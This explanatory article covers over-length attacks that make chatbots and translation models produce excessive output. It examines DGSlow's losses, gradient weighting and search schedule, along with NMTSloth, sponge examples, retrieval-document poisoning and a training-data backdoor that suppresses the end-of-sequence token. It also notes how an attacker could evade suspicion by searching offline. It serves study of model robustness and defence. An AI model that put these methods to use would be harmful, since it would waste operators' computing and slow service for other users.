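# Attacks that make chatbots give overly long replies, and their effect on quality and safety

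## What an over-length attack is and how a chatbot decides to stop

An over-length attack makes a chatbot, or another model that generates text, write much more than its task needs. The attacker either chooses an input that has this effect or tampers with the model itself. Chatbots write in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Each token takes computing time, so a longer reply costs the operator more and makes users wait longer. Some researchers think longer replies are also worse.

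An over-length attack can lengthen a reply by about one sentence or by thousands of tokens. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Multi-Objective Adversarial Attack on Dialogue Generation*, tested a method called DGSlow on DialoGPT, a small conversational model trained on Reddit threads. DGSlow replaced at most five words of the incoming message with words of similar meaning. On Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which each speaker plays a character from a short description, this raised the average reply from 15.22 tokens to 25.72. Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, added an optimised prefix to grade-school arithmetic problems and sent them to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Its average output rose from 240 tokens to 2,860. Despite their difference in size, both models end a reply in the same way.

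### How a reply ends

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the conversation so far and the part of the reply already written. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. One token in the vocabulary is the end-of-sequence token, or EOS. The reply ends when the software picks EOS or when the reply reaches the output cap, the maximum number of tokens the operator allows. Apart from this cap, nothing fixes the reply's length in advance. The probability of picking EOS at a given step is called the stop probability.

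Each token needs another pass through the model, and the passes must run one after another because each takes the previous token as part of its input. Time and energy therefore rise with the length of the output. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), describes this growth as linear in the number of steps, with each step also needing gradually more time and energy as the text before it gets longer.

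A small change to the input can make the output much longer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *NMTSloth*, inserted one letter into a German sentence and gave it to a popular public translation model. The translation took 20.382 seconds instead of 0.876. Since the input was only one character longer, nearly all of the extra time came from the output. Translation models often have caps high enough to allow such long outputs. Of 1,455 public models whose settings the team examined, 1,370 had a cap between 500 and 600 tokens, far above the length of an ordinary translated sentence. Developers set the cap this high to stop runaway loops without cutting off genuine long outputs, and normal inputs rarely produce outputs that reach it.

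### The arithmetic of stopping

A simple model shows how sensitive length is to the stop probability. Suppose that the stop probability has the same value *p* at every step and that the cap is *B* tokens. A reply reaches its *k*-th token only if it failed to stop at each of the *k* − 1 steps before, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1). Adding these probabilities up from the first token to the *B*-th gives the expected length, with EOS itself counted as a token:

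expected length = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*B*) / *p*

When the cap is far away, the term (1 − *p*)^*B* is close to zero and the expected length is just 1/*p*. With a cap of 1,000 tokens the formula gives these values:

| Stop probability per token | Expected length | Replies with no EOS in 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1/15 (6.7%) | 15 | almost none |
| 1/25 (4%) | 25 | almost none |
| 0.01 | 100 | almost none |
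| 0.001 | about 632 | 37% |
| 0.0001 | about 952 | 90% |

In this model, the change that DGSlow produced in DialoGPT corresponds to a fall in the stop probability *p* from 6.7% to 4%, less than three percentage points. Because length is proportional to 1/*p*, the same absolute change has a much larger effect when *p* is already small. An attacker who lowers *p* from 1% to 0.1% turns a paragraph into several pages.

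Once *p* is near zero, the cap determines the reply's length. The same attack makes a 15-token reply 67 times as long if the cap is 1,000 tokens and 267 times as long if it is 4,000. Gu and colleagues also note that when an attack reaches the cap, the multiple a paper reports depends largely on how high the cap was set. Multiples from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

Miao and colleagues also count length as the number of steps to the first EOS or to the cap, whichever comes sooner. They prove a lower bound on expected length, assuming that the stop probability stays under a certain ceiling in every reply that has not yet ended. The result depends mostly on that assumption, since a low stop probability leads to long output almost by definition. Only the measured lengths can show whether a given attack keeps the probability low.

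Real stop probabilities vary widely from step to step. EOS is very unlikely in the middle of a phrase, but it may be the most likely token after a full stop that completes an answer. The formula can be generalized to allow for this. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the chances of stopping at each step among replies that have got that far, the probability of reaching token *k* is the product of (1 − *p*₁), (1 − *p*₂) and so on up to step *k* − 1. The expected length is again the sum of these products up to the cap.

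The general form matters because of the repetition loop, a state in which each repeated phrase makes the next repetition more likely. The model's own output is part of its input, so a phrase that has already appeared five times in a row is very likely to appear a sixth time. The probabilities at each step must add up to one, so as the probability of the next repeated word approaches one, the probability of EOS falls towards zero. A constant stop probability *p*, however small, would eventually end every reply even without a length cap, but a falling one may not. For example, if the stop probability were 1/4 at the first token, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, half of all replies would never end without a cap.

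The direct evidence for this account is weaker than the arithmetic. In their survey, Gu and colleagues describe LoopLLM, an attack that tries to start such a loop. Its outputs reached over 90% of the cap, against about 20% for attacks that only try to suppress EOS. Gu and colleagues attribute the gap to control over EOS weakening as the output grows. These lengths are what one would expect if the loop sustained itself, but they don't measure the stop probability at each step.

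### Wrong answers and expensive answers

Security researchers usually sort attacks by whether they violate the confidentiality of information, its integrity, or the availability of a service. Most attacks on language models target integrity, trying to produce a wrong translation, a wrong label or a forbidden answer. An availability attack tries to make the service too slow or too expensive to run, and it can succeed even if the answer is right. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) described availability as the one of these three that machine-learning research had overlooked.

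In ordinary computing, the closest equivalent to an over-length attack is denial of service, in which an attacker floods a server with traffic. Operators can counter a flood by counting requests and blocking the sender. But an over-length attack makes a chatbot do a great deal of work with one well-formed request of normal size, so a filter that counts requests or measures their size may not detect it. Gu and colleagues see a closer parallel in inputs that force a search routine into its slowest path.

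Making a reply less correct does not by itself make it longer. Chen and colleagues ran four existing attacks on translation quality against three translation systems and counted decoding steps. At the smallest edit size, those attacks changed the count by between −8% and +19% on average. Their own method, which targets the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, raised it by between 25% and 2,698% with one edited character or token. DGSlow, by Li and colleagues, relies on the reverse effect, using longer replies to lower quality. It includes length among the attacker's goals but measures success by how far the reply drifts from a reference reply, so it is partly a length attack and partly a quality attack.

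Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how strongly each word of the input affects the stop probability. The attacker then changes the words that affect it most, as DGSlow does. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the replies. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who can query the target freely and time its answers from blind ones, who can only send inputs that worked on a different model.

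In their translation experiments, inputs built with full (white-box) access to the target raised its time and energy use by 26 to 43 times, while inputs carried over from another model raised them by 1.6 to 3.3 times. The lower figures seem more relevant to a commercial chatbot with secret weights, though this comparison is old and covers only translation models. Miao and colleagues note that many public services run models whose weights anyone can download, which makes white-box attacks possible there too.

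### Who pays for the long reply

In the simplest form of the attack, the person who writes the message also receives the long reply, so it is not obvious who is harmed.

An over-length attack harms the operator, who pays for the computation, and other customers whose requests run on the same hardware. The operator can recover the expense if the service charges by the token, but not if access is free or covered by a flat subscription. In *NaturalSloth*, Chen, Li and colleagues point out that long generations occupy shared processors, which raises delay and lowers throughput for everyone using them. They also found that an attacker may not need to alter the text in any special way. Natural-sounding instructions for impractical and meaningless tasks were enough to cause excessive output, which makes it hard to distinguish an attacker from a customer with a foolish request.

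Poor quality, by contrast, harms nobody else in this arrangement, because only the attacker reads the bad reply. This limits DGSlow as an attack on quality, since it alters the words of the same speaker the chatbot answers. The experiment still shows how fragile the model is, but to worsen what somebody else reads, the attacker would need a way into that person's conversation.

A chatbot that searches the web or works through a folder reads text its user did not write, and an attacker can plant material there. Miao and colleagues mention polluted documents and code repositories. Gu and colleagues describe RA-ICA, an attack that adds documents to the collection from which a chatbot retrieves its material. It raised token use by up to 13.1 times and succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, and the answers stayed correct. The user waits longer and perhaps pays more, but has little reason to suspect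 an attack.

An attacker can also tamper with the model before anyone uses it. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) showed that someone who controls a few of the updates to a model during training can make it use more energy and time on every input. Developers give away that much control when they outsource training to an untrusted firm or combine updates from many participants. This attack works on neural networks generally and doesn't require longer text, but tampering with a model can also lengthen its replies. Gu and colleagues cite a case in which poisoning under 1% of the training data taught a model never to emit EOS when a trigger appeared, and later safety training didn't remove the behavior. They cite another in which flipping between one and four bits of a model's stored weights suppressed EOS for any query. Removing a planted document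 ends the attack that relies on it, but an altered model keeps overproducing for every user, or for every user who hits the trigger, until its owner repairs or replaces it.

The last route is through a third-party service that forwards users' requests to a model. Many people use such services, which can add text to a request without the user seeing it. Miao and colleagues include untrustworthy proxies of this kind among their scenarios. A proxy that bills by the token would profit from the longer replies.

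### From sponge examples to NMTSloth

The idea grew out of work on energy use more than on text. Shumailov and colleagues noticed that a neural network can use very different amounts of time and energy on two inputs of the same size. They searched for the inputs that use the most, which they named sponge examples. Their black-box search imitates breeding. It starts from a pool of random strings, measures how much time or energy the target uses on each, keeps the top tenth, splices and mutates these, and repeats.

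The search found two ways to make language models do more computation. One was to use unfamiliar strings, which break into more tokens: the rare word "athazagoraphobia" makes four, and the same word with one wrong letter makes seven. The other was to use inputs that lengthen the output, and the two effects compound. Against Microsoft's Azure translation service, inputs of only 50 characters drew responses of thousands of characters, and the response time rose from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. The 6-second figure is more reliable than the paper's "6000×" slowdown, because that ratio depends heavily on the tiny baseline and the researchers suspected that caching on Microsoft's side was affecting their timings.

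For NMTSloth, Chen and colleagues concentrated on delaying the end-of-sequence (EOS) token rather than searching more generally for inputs that require a lot of computation. At each position in the current translation, they add the probability of EOS to the probability of the token the model now prefers. They average these sums over all positions and compute which input token most influences the result. They include the second probability because the tokens already written affect when EOS comes, so it also helps to move the model away from its current translation. The program then edits the influential token by inserting a character, swapping in another token, or substituting a word that preserves the grammatical structure. It tries all the candidates on the model and keeps the one that gives the longest output. Of the three systems tested, the one with a cap of 512 tokens showed the biggest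 increases. The other two had caps of 200, which left less room for longer output.

*LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2024) extended this work from three translation systems to nine models, including some for sentence completion and writing code. Adding one character increased a code-writing model's running time from 0.58 seconds to 9.13. The paper also introduced a black-box version, which finds the influential tokens by causal inference instead of gradients. Li and colleagues adapted NMTSloth to conversation, where the model answers a whole chat history and the attacker controls only the latest message. They used this adaptation as a baseline for DGSlow.

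## How DGSlow rewrites a chat message to lengthen the reply

In Li and colleagues' setup for DGSlow, the chatbot plays speaker A and the attacker plays speaker B. Before each reply, the chatbot receives a persona (a few sentences describing A), the conversation so far and B's new message. DGSlow can alter only the new message.

The fixed text makes the attack harder. If eight earlier lines are about gardening, the chatbot still has plenty of evidence for a sensible reply after an attacker changes three words of the ninth. Li and colleagues argue that attacks aimed only at making the reply less accurate therefore achieve little in dialogue. They keep the history fixed because nobody can rewrite what both speakers have already said. However, half of that history is B's earlier messages, which an attacker could have shaped by planning several turns ahead. DGSlow treats each turn as a separate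 problem.

The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) covers several attacks on dialogue models that came before DGSlow. In one from 2018, He and Glass used gradients to find inputs that drew particular offensive replies. In another from 2019, Liu and colleagues searched for such inputs by reinforcement learning, without access to the model's internals. DGSlow added reply length as a goal. Li and colleagues describe their work as the first on how well large language models in dialogue systems withstand adversarial attacks, but this is true only in a narrow sense.

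### Two goals for one message

The attacker's underlying aim is still to get a bad reply. Each message has a reference reply, and the attacker looks for an altered message whose reply scores as low as possible against that reference. The altered message must stay close in meaning to the original.

Li and colleagues made longer replies a goal of the attack because they noticed that changes to the message that lengthened the reply also tended to move it further from the reference. They inferred that the two goals are correlated and that pursuing both would work better than only trying to lower accuracy. A reply can differ from the reference and still be good, so this observation is more about scores than quality.

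They express the two goals as two quantities. Generation length is the number of tokens in the chatbot's reply. Targeted Confidence, or TC, measures how likely the chatbot finds the reference reply. To compute it, the software feeds the reference to the model one token at a time, notes the probability the model gave each token before seeing it, and adds these up:

TC = *p*(*r*₁) + *p*(*r*₂) + … + *p*(*r*ₘ)

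Here *r*₁ to *r*ₘ are the tokens of the reference. Each probability depends on the persona, the history, the altered message and the preceding reference tokens. For a reference of ten tokens, TC lies between 0 and 10.

DGSlow searches for a message with low TC and high generation length. Of these, only length is measured on the reply the chatbot actually writes. A low TC means the altered message has steered the model away from one particular answer, but the model may give another answer that is just as good.

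### The losses

DGSlow chooses which words to change by estimating how strongly each one affects the two goals. Gradients can provide this estimate, but only for quantities that vary smoothly, and length changes in whole-number steps. DGSlow therefore uses losses, which are smooth quantities that the attacker tries to minimize.

For accuracy, the loss is the log-likelihood of the reference reply:

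*L*_ll = log *p*(*r*₁) + log *p*(*r*₂) + … + log *p*(*r*ₘ)

The log-likelihood resembles TC but weights tokens differently. If an edit lowers a reference token's probability from 0.9 to 0.5, TC falls by 0.4 and the log-likelihood by about 0.59. If it instead lowers an already unlikely token's probability from 0.02 to 0.002, TC falls by only 0.018, but the log-likelihood falls by about 2.3. DGSlow uses the log-likelihood to choose which words to change and TC to judge the result, so changing a word that looks promising at the first stage may barely lower TC.

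For length, the loss targets EOS. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability, but only relative to the other logits: adding ten to all of them changes nothing. The EOS loss accordingly compares the EOS logit with the average logit at the same position, where each token counts in proportion to its probability. It adds these differences over all positions:

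*L*_eos = Σ (EOS logit − expected logit)

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens, where EOS has a logit of 1 and the two ordinary words have logits of 3 each, the stop probability is 6.3% and the difference in the formula is −1.87. If an edit lowers the EOS logit to 0, the stop probability falls to 2.4% and the difference to −2.93. If the stop probability were the same at every step and the length cap were too high to matter, the expected length would rise from about 16 tokens to about 41.

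Li and colleagues call DGSlow's EOS loss a binary cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of error for yes-or-no predictions, but the formula they give is a difference of logits. They also simplify by treating each position separately, although earlier tokens affect when the model stops. NMTSloth partly accounted for this effect.

A third loss is meant to protect the meaning of the message. It equals 0.7 minus the similarity between the altered and original messages, or zero if the similarity is above 0.7. DGSlow adds it to the EOS loss with a weight of 1 to get the stop loss, *L*_stop.

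As Li and colleagues describe the procedure, this penalty seems to have no effect. DGSlow computes gradients first on the original message, whose similarity to itself is 1, and later on altered messages that have already passed a filter requiring a similarity above 0.7. The penalty is zero in both cases, so only the filter keeps the altered messages close in meaning to the original.

### Weighing the two gradients

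DGSlow now has one gradient for the log-likelihood and one for the stop loss. Both are taken with respect to the embeddings of the input words, the lists of numbers that represent those words in the model. The two gradients may conflict, since a change that makes the reference less likely could also make the reply shorter. Li and colleagues expect the two goals to be correlated but accept that the losses can conflict to some extent.

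Li and colleagues add the gradients using weights that they recompute from the gradients themselves. Fixed weights would be simpler, but someone would have to tune them by hand. The recomputation technique comes from multi-objective optimization, the study of problems with several goals that cannot all be fully met. Sener and Koltun (2018) had already adapted it to neural networks that learn several tasks at once, in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*.

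DGSlow aims to keep making small changes that lower both losses until it reaches a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change lowers both. After that, the attacker has to trade one goal against the other.

In symbols, let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the two gradients and let *α* be a number between 0 and 1. The method chooses the *α* that makes the combination

*g* = *α* *g*₁ + (1 − *α*) *g*₂

as short as possible. If the shortest combination has length zero, the two gradients pull in exactly opposite directions or one of them has vanished, and the point is Pareto-stationary. Otherwise, a small step against *g* lowers both losses. With only two gradients, ordinary calculus gives the answer:

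*α* = (*g*₂ − *g*₁) · *g*₂ / |*g*₁ − *g*₂|²

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the method uses 0 or 1 instead. The formula fails only when the two gradients are identical, in which case any *α* works.

For example, if *g*₁ is (1, 0) and *g*₂ is (0, 3), then *α* is 9/10 and the combination is (0.9, 0.3). A small step against this combination lowers both losses at the same rate, but the combination points mostly along *g*₁, the shorter gradient. In *Leveraging convergence behavior to balance conflicting tasks in multi-task learning*, Nakamura, Grassi and Wolf (2022) warn that when losses differ in scale, the method favors whichever has the smaller gradient. They correct for this by first scaling every gradient to the same length.

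Li and colleagues don't describe such a correction. One of their losses sums log probabilities and the other sums raw logits, so the balance between accuracy and length depends partly on the units. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the same concern about scale and cautions that, in neural networks, a Pareto-stationary point may not be the best available compromise.

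These problems are less serious because DGSlow uses the combined gradient only to rank words by their influence, and then tries out replacements. It can't follow the gradient, because an attacker can't shift a word slightly in some direction and has to replace it with another. Li and colleagues say their optimizer estimates a Pareto-stationary solution, but the search never looks for such a point or checks whether it has reached one.

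### One round of the search

DGSlow starts with the original message, computes the combined gradient, and scores each word by averaging that word's gradient over all the numbers in its embedding (768 for DialoGPT). It then sorts the words from the highest score to the lowest, leaving out any it has already replaced. If the procedure works exactly as described, a word with a strong influence could score near zero because the positive and negative numbers in its gradient cancel. Ranking words by the length of their gradients would avoid this.

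For each position, DGSlow blanks out the word and uses BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps in text, to generate 50 candidates. BERT takes the rest of the sentence into account, so its suggestions usually read more naturally than entries from a list of synonyms. But a word that fits the gap may change the meaning, as when "cold" replaces "hot" in "the soup was hot". DGSlow therefore uses WordNet, a database of relations between words, to remove antonyms of the original word. This would remove "cold" but not "salty". In one of Li and colleagues' examples, "eat" became "take".

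Each remaining candidate gives a complete altered message, which must pass two checks. First, DGSlow uses a grammar checker to count errors and rejects the message if it has more than the original. (Li and colleagues write that it must have fewer, but that would rule out every change to a correct sentence.) Second, a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns both messages into vectors. DGSlow rejects the altered message unless the cosine of the angle between the vectors exceeds 0.7, where 1 means they point the same way. Both checks are against the original message rather than the previous round's version, so small changes can't add up to a large drift unnoticed.

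Neither check involves the chatbot under attack. Only the messages that pass go to the chatbot, and DGSlow gives each of them a fitness score:

fitness = generation length / TC

Suppose the original message draws a reply of 16 tokens and has a TC of 4, so its fitness is 16/4 = 4. A replacement that lengthens the reply to 24 tokens and leaves TC unchanged scores 6. Another that halves TC and leaves the length at 16 scores 8, so the search selects it even though it doesn't lengthen the reply.

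DGSlow keeps two messages after each round and starts the next round from both. Each round replaces one word, and there are at most five rounds, so the final message differs from the original by at most five words. Keeping more messages helps only a little. When Li and colleagues raised the number kept from one to five, the success rate rose from 46.98% to 49.32% and the average reply grew from 15.93 tokens to 19.15.

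### When the search turns random

The obvious way to choose the two messages is to take those with the highest fitness, which is called greedy search. Its weakness is that the best first replacement may lead to a dead end, while a slightly worse one would have allowed a better combination later. Random choice avoids this trap but wastes most of its attempts. DGSlow starts greedily and turns random later, according to this quantity:

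*ξ* = (*t* − 1) *e*^(*q* − 1) / (*T* − 1)

Here *t* is the current round, *T* is the maximum number of rounds, and *q* is the average cosine similarity between the original message and the altered messages that passed the checks. DGSlow chooses at random if *ξ* is above 0.5 and greedily otherwise. *ξ* depends on *q* so that DGSlow starts choosing at random sooner when the alterations have so far changed the message little.

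With five rounds and an average similarity of 0.9, the factor *e*^(*q* − 1) is about 0.905. The middle column of the table shows the resulting values of *ξ*, and the columns on either side show the ends of the range that the similarity check permits.

| Round | *q* = 0.7 | *q* = 0.9 | *q* = 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | greedy |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.25 | greedy |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.50 | greedy |
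| 4 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.75 | random |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1 | random |

The choice is the same in all three columns. In round 3, *ξ* cannot exceed 0.5, because *q* cannot exceed 1. In round 4, *ξ* would stay at or below 0.5 only if *q* were under about 0.59, but the check has already removed every message with *q* at or below 0.7. With Li and colleagues' settings, the search they call adaptive therefore follows a fixed schedule of three greedy rounds and then two random ones. With ten rounds, the switch would depend on the similarity and come somewhere between the sixth round and the eighth.

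Li and colleagues do not specify which of the messages found during the search becomes the final attack. A random choice in the last two rounds can discard the best message so far, so a sensible implementation would store that message and return it at the end.

### What each part contributes

Li and colleagues ran an ablation study, in which they removed parts of DGSlow to find out which ones matter. They attacked BART, a general-purpose text model with 139 million parameters, using conversations from Persona-Chat, Blended Skill Talk, ConvAI2, and Empathetic Dialogues, a collection in which people talk about emotional experiences.

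An attack counted as successful if the altered message kept a similarity above 0.7 to the original and the reply matched the reference less well than before. The measure of the match was the average of three word-overlap scores (BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR), and any fall in that average was enough.

| How DGSlow chooses messages | Gradient used to rank words | Fitness score | Blended Skill Talk | Persona-Chat | ConvAI2 | Empathetic Dialogues |
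|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | stop loss only | not used | 30.29% | 61.21% | 30.87% | 52.46% |
| Greedy | stop loss only | length only | 46.29% | 85.69% | 48.99% | 86.89% |
| Greedy, then random | stop loss only | length only | 46.33% | 88.34% | 50.68% | 89.51% |
| Greedy, then random | stop loss only | length / TC | 48.33% | 90.16% | 49.65% | 90.25% |
| Greedy, then random | both losses | length only | 46.29% | 92.24% | 52.39% | 92.38% |
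| Greedy, then random (full DGSlow) | both losses | length / TC | 48.00% | 96.55% | 56.61% | 98.36% |

Most of the improvement over random search comes from keeping the messages that draw the longest replies. On Empathetic Dialogues, greedy search, which does this, succeeded in 86.89% of cases and random search in 52.46%, a gap of 34 points. The other refinements together added another 11 points. Random search's success rate also shows how lenient the criterion is, because an arbitrary change to a message will alter the reply somehow, and an altered reply will often overlap a little less with the reference.

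Switching to random choice in the later rounds added 2.6 points on Empathetic Dialogues and almost nothing on Blended Skill Talk. Using the reference reply in the search helped more, but mainly when it was used in both the fitness score and the gradient. On Empathetic Dialogues, using TC in the fitness score added 0.7 points by itself, combining the two gradients added 2.9 by itself, and doing both added 8.9. Persona-Chat and ConvAI2 show the same pattern. A plausible reason is that the combined gradient finds words that affect both goals, and the combined score then keeps the replacements that serve both.

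On Blended Skill Talk, however, the full method did slightly worse than the version that used the reference only in the fitness score (48.00% against 48.33%). Differences this small may be due to chance. On Empathetic Dialogues, the figures for random search, greedy search and the full method exactly match 32, 53 and 60 successes out of 61. If the sample was that small, a gain of two or three points amounts to one or two messages. Even then, the large gap between random and greedy search would be unlikely to be due to chance. The figures for the versions in between don't fit a count out of 61, so this estimate of the sample size is uncertain.

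The ablation also lacks a version that targets accuracy alone. Every version in the table ranks words by the stop loss, alone or in combination, and every version that scores its candidates counts length. The table can therefore show what the reference reply adds to a length attack, but not how much targeting length helps an attack on accuracy, which was the original reason for the design. For that, Li and colleagues compare DGSlow with older accuracy attacks, which also differ from it in how they search.

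### What the attacker needs

DGSlow is a white-box attack, so it needs the chatbot's weights, or at least a copy of the same model. Li and colleagues added the five-word limit and the similarity check so that the altered message would still look ordinary. An attacker who didn't mind sending strange text could drop both.

The attacker also needs a reference reply, because the log-likelihood and TC are both defined by it. In the experiments, the datasets supplied one for every message. For Persona-Chat and Blended Skill Talk it was an annotated suggestion, and for the other two it was what the second speaker had said. A live conversation has no reference reply. An attacker could probably use the chatbot's normal reply to the unaltered message instead, but the attack would then push the chatbot away from its usual answer, whether or not that answer was good. The EOS loss needs no reference,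 so an attacker who only wants longer replies could do without one.

Li and colleagues allowed every method up to 2,000 queries to the chatbot per message, a limit DGSlow can reach quickly. If a ten-word message had 50 candidates for each word and every candidate passed the checks, the first round would require 500 queries. The second would start from two messages with nine unchanged words each and require 900, and the third would require 800, so the search would reach the limit during the third round. In practice, the checks remove some candidates before they reach the chatbot, and the ranking lets the search try the most influential words first. An operator who saw hundreds of near-identical messages in a row would still have reason to be suspicious. An attacker with a private copy of the model could run the whole search there and send only the result.

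Li and colleagues suggest that DGSlow could easily be converted into a black-box attack by ranking words by their effect on the fitness score instead of by gradients. The attacker would no longer need the chatbot's weights, but would still need TC, the part of the score made up of the probabilities that the chatbot assigns to a reply somebody else has written. A service that returns only text doesn't reveal these probabilities, but the attacker could still count the tokens in each reply and search by length alone. The greedy version in the ablation scored its candidates by length alone, although it still used gradients to choose which words to replace.

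## Tests on Persona-Chat, Empathetic Dialogues and two other dialogue datasets

Li and colleagues tested DGSlow on four datasets of casual conversation: Persona-Chat, ConvAI2, Empathetic Dialogues and Blended Skill Talk. Researchers built all four to train and test chatbots that make small talk, and most of their messages are a sentence or two long.

### How the datasets were made

Zhang, Dinan and colleagues built Persona-Chat (*Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, 2018) because the chatbots of the time had no consistent personality and often gave answers like "I don't know". They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to write 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each. They then paired workers at random, gave each a persona and asked them to get to know each other in messages of at most 15 words. Researchers can use the resulting 10,907 conversations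 to test whether a chatbot stays in character. Zhang and colleagues checked this by asking people who had just finished a chat to pick their partner's persona out of two. People picked correctly 95% of the time when the partner was human.

ConvAI2 was a 2018 chatbot competition whose data derive from Persona-Chat. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, describe a training set of 17,878 conversations and a new, hidden test set of 1,015. In the competition's evaluation, messages between two people averaged 13.7 words. The dataset tests much the same skill as Persona-Chat. Dinan and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a meet-and-greet task, with shallow topics and no need for long-term memory or deeper reasoning.

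*Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) introduces Empathetic Dialogues, a dataset of 24,850 conversations between pairs of workers. Each worker chose from emotion words, such as "proud" or "afraid", drawn from a list of 32. They described a situation when they had felt that way, then talked about it with another worker, who saw neither the word nor the description. Conversations have four to eight messages, with an average of 4.31, and messages average 15.2 words. A chatbot takes the listener's part, so the dataset tests whether it can recognize a feeling and respond to it.

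*Can You Put it All Together* (Smith, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) introduced Blended Skill Talk to test whether a chatbot can switch between talking about itself, showing empathy and sharing knowledge. Each conversation opens with two messages from ConvAI2, Empathetic Dialogues or Wizard of Wikipedia, whose conversations draw on encyclopedia articles. Workers then continued the conversation, each with two persona sentences from ConvAI2. The dataset has roughly 6,800 conversations, with an average of 11.2 messages in the training set, and no message is longer than 30 words.

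The four datasets are not independent tests, because ConvAI2 is based on Persona-Chat, and Blended Skill Talk borrows from ConvAI2 and Empathetic Dialogues. None of them includes a task for the chatbot to complete or a question with one right answer, so tests on them can show that an attack changes small talk but not that it causes errors in practical work.

### Which conversations and references DGSlow used

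Some of the dataset sizes that Li and colleagues list don't match the datasets' names. They list 17,878 training conversations for Persona-Chat, which is more than the original dataset contains and exactly the size of ConvAI2's training set. For ConvAI2 they list 3,495, which is exactly the number of conversations between people and bots in the set described by Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for conv_ai_2*. The code that loads this set, Hugging Face's *conv ai 2*, takes it from a file named after the ConvAI2 competition's "wild" evaluation, in which volunteers chatted with the competing bots on Facebook Messenger and Telegram. Li and colleagues therefore probably used ConvAI2's training data under the name Persona-Chat and the volunteers' chats under the name ConvAI2.

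If so, Li and colleagues' ConvAI2 results are hard to interpret. Dinan and colleagues excluded the volunteers' chats from the competition's results because many were senseless, offensive or contrary to the instructions. In one chat, the volunteer typed little except "Bye" and then gave the bot 5 out of 5. For ConvAI2, Li and colleagues used the actual next reply in the conversation as the reference, and in the volunteers' chats that reply could be the output of a 2018 bot.

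They used the actual reply, written by a person, for Empathetic Dialogues too. This dataset has no personas, so they gave the chatbot only the conversation. Their test conversations had five to eight turns. If a turn means one message, this sample was unusual, because conversations in Empathetic Dialogues have at least four messages and average 4.31, so at most 31% have five or more.

For Blended Skill Talk, the references were suggestions that come with the dataset. Smith and colleagues had shown these to one of the two workers in each conversation as inspiration. At each of that worker's turns, three models each retrieved one line from their training conversations, and the worker could use a line, edit it or ignore all three. Workers used a suggestion in only 20.5% of turns. In the rest, the reference was a line that the worker had seen and decided not to send, so moving away from it doesn't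 make a reply worse. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "blended_skill_talk"* lists the three suggestions separately, and Li and colleagues don't explain which one they used or whether they combined them.

Li and colleagues also mention annotated suggestions for Persona-Chat, but Zhang and colleagues describe none in their account of the data collection. Persona-Chat does have a multiple-choice test in which a model must pick the real next message from a list that also contains 19 messages from other conversations. Li and colleagues may have meant the real message on this list, in which case the reference was what a person wrote.

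### The models and the rival attacks

Li and colleagues attacked DialoGPT-small (117 million parameters) and two general-purpose text models, BART-base (139 million) and T5-small (60 million). All three are now mainly of historical interest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Miao and colleagues attacked in 2026, has more than 11,000 times as many parameters as BART-base.

For comparison, Li and colleagues adapted five earlier white-box attacks to dialogue. Four of them target accuracy:

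- FD (2016) replaces words according to their gradients.
- HotFlip (2018) swaps words or single characters.
- TextBugger (2019) also changes words and characters, using a greedy search.
- UAT (2019) inserts extra text.

Four attacks were designed to make the reference reply less likely. A fifth, NMTSloth, targets only length and doesn't use the reference. Li and colleagues tested the attacks on 100 randomly chosen conversations from each dataset.

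### Lengths and success rates

The table gives the average reply length in tokens and the attack success rate (ASR). The column for accuracy-based attacks shows whichever of the four attacks had the highest ASR in that row.

| Dataset | Model | Normal length | NMTSloth length | DGSlow length | Best accuracy-based ASR | NMTSloth ASR | DGSlow ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona-Chat | DialoGPT | 15.22 | 22.01 | 25.72 | 56.67% | 66.67% | 70.00% |
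| Persona-Chat | BART | 13.65 | 29.09 | 31.94 | 61.21% | 95.69% | 96.55% |
| Persona-Chat | T5 | 13.12 | 30.37 | 32.17 | 43.10% | 87.93% | 90.33% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | DialoGPT | 14.47 | 23.76 | 24.72 | 52.73% | 65.45% | 69.81% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | BART | 14.69 | 29.98 | 34.28 | 70.49% | 86.89% | 98.36% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | T5 | 15.20 | 35.90 | 38.82 | 47.54% | 90.16% | 94.16% |
| ConvAI2 | DialoGPT | 12.38 | 20.79 | 28.54 | 42.86% | 61.90% | 64.29% |
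| ConvAI2 | BART | 10.64 | 23.01 | 23.84 | 34.90% | 52.35% | 56.61% |
| ConvAI2 | T5 | 13.25 | 21.27 | 22.32 | 30.20% | 51.68% | 53.02% |
| Blended Skill Talk | DialoGPT | 16.05 | 22.23 | 25.54 | 39.29% | 55.36% | 71.43% |
| Blended Skill Talk | BART | 14.94 | 23.74 | 23.50 | 29.14% | 42.45% | 48.00% |
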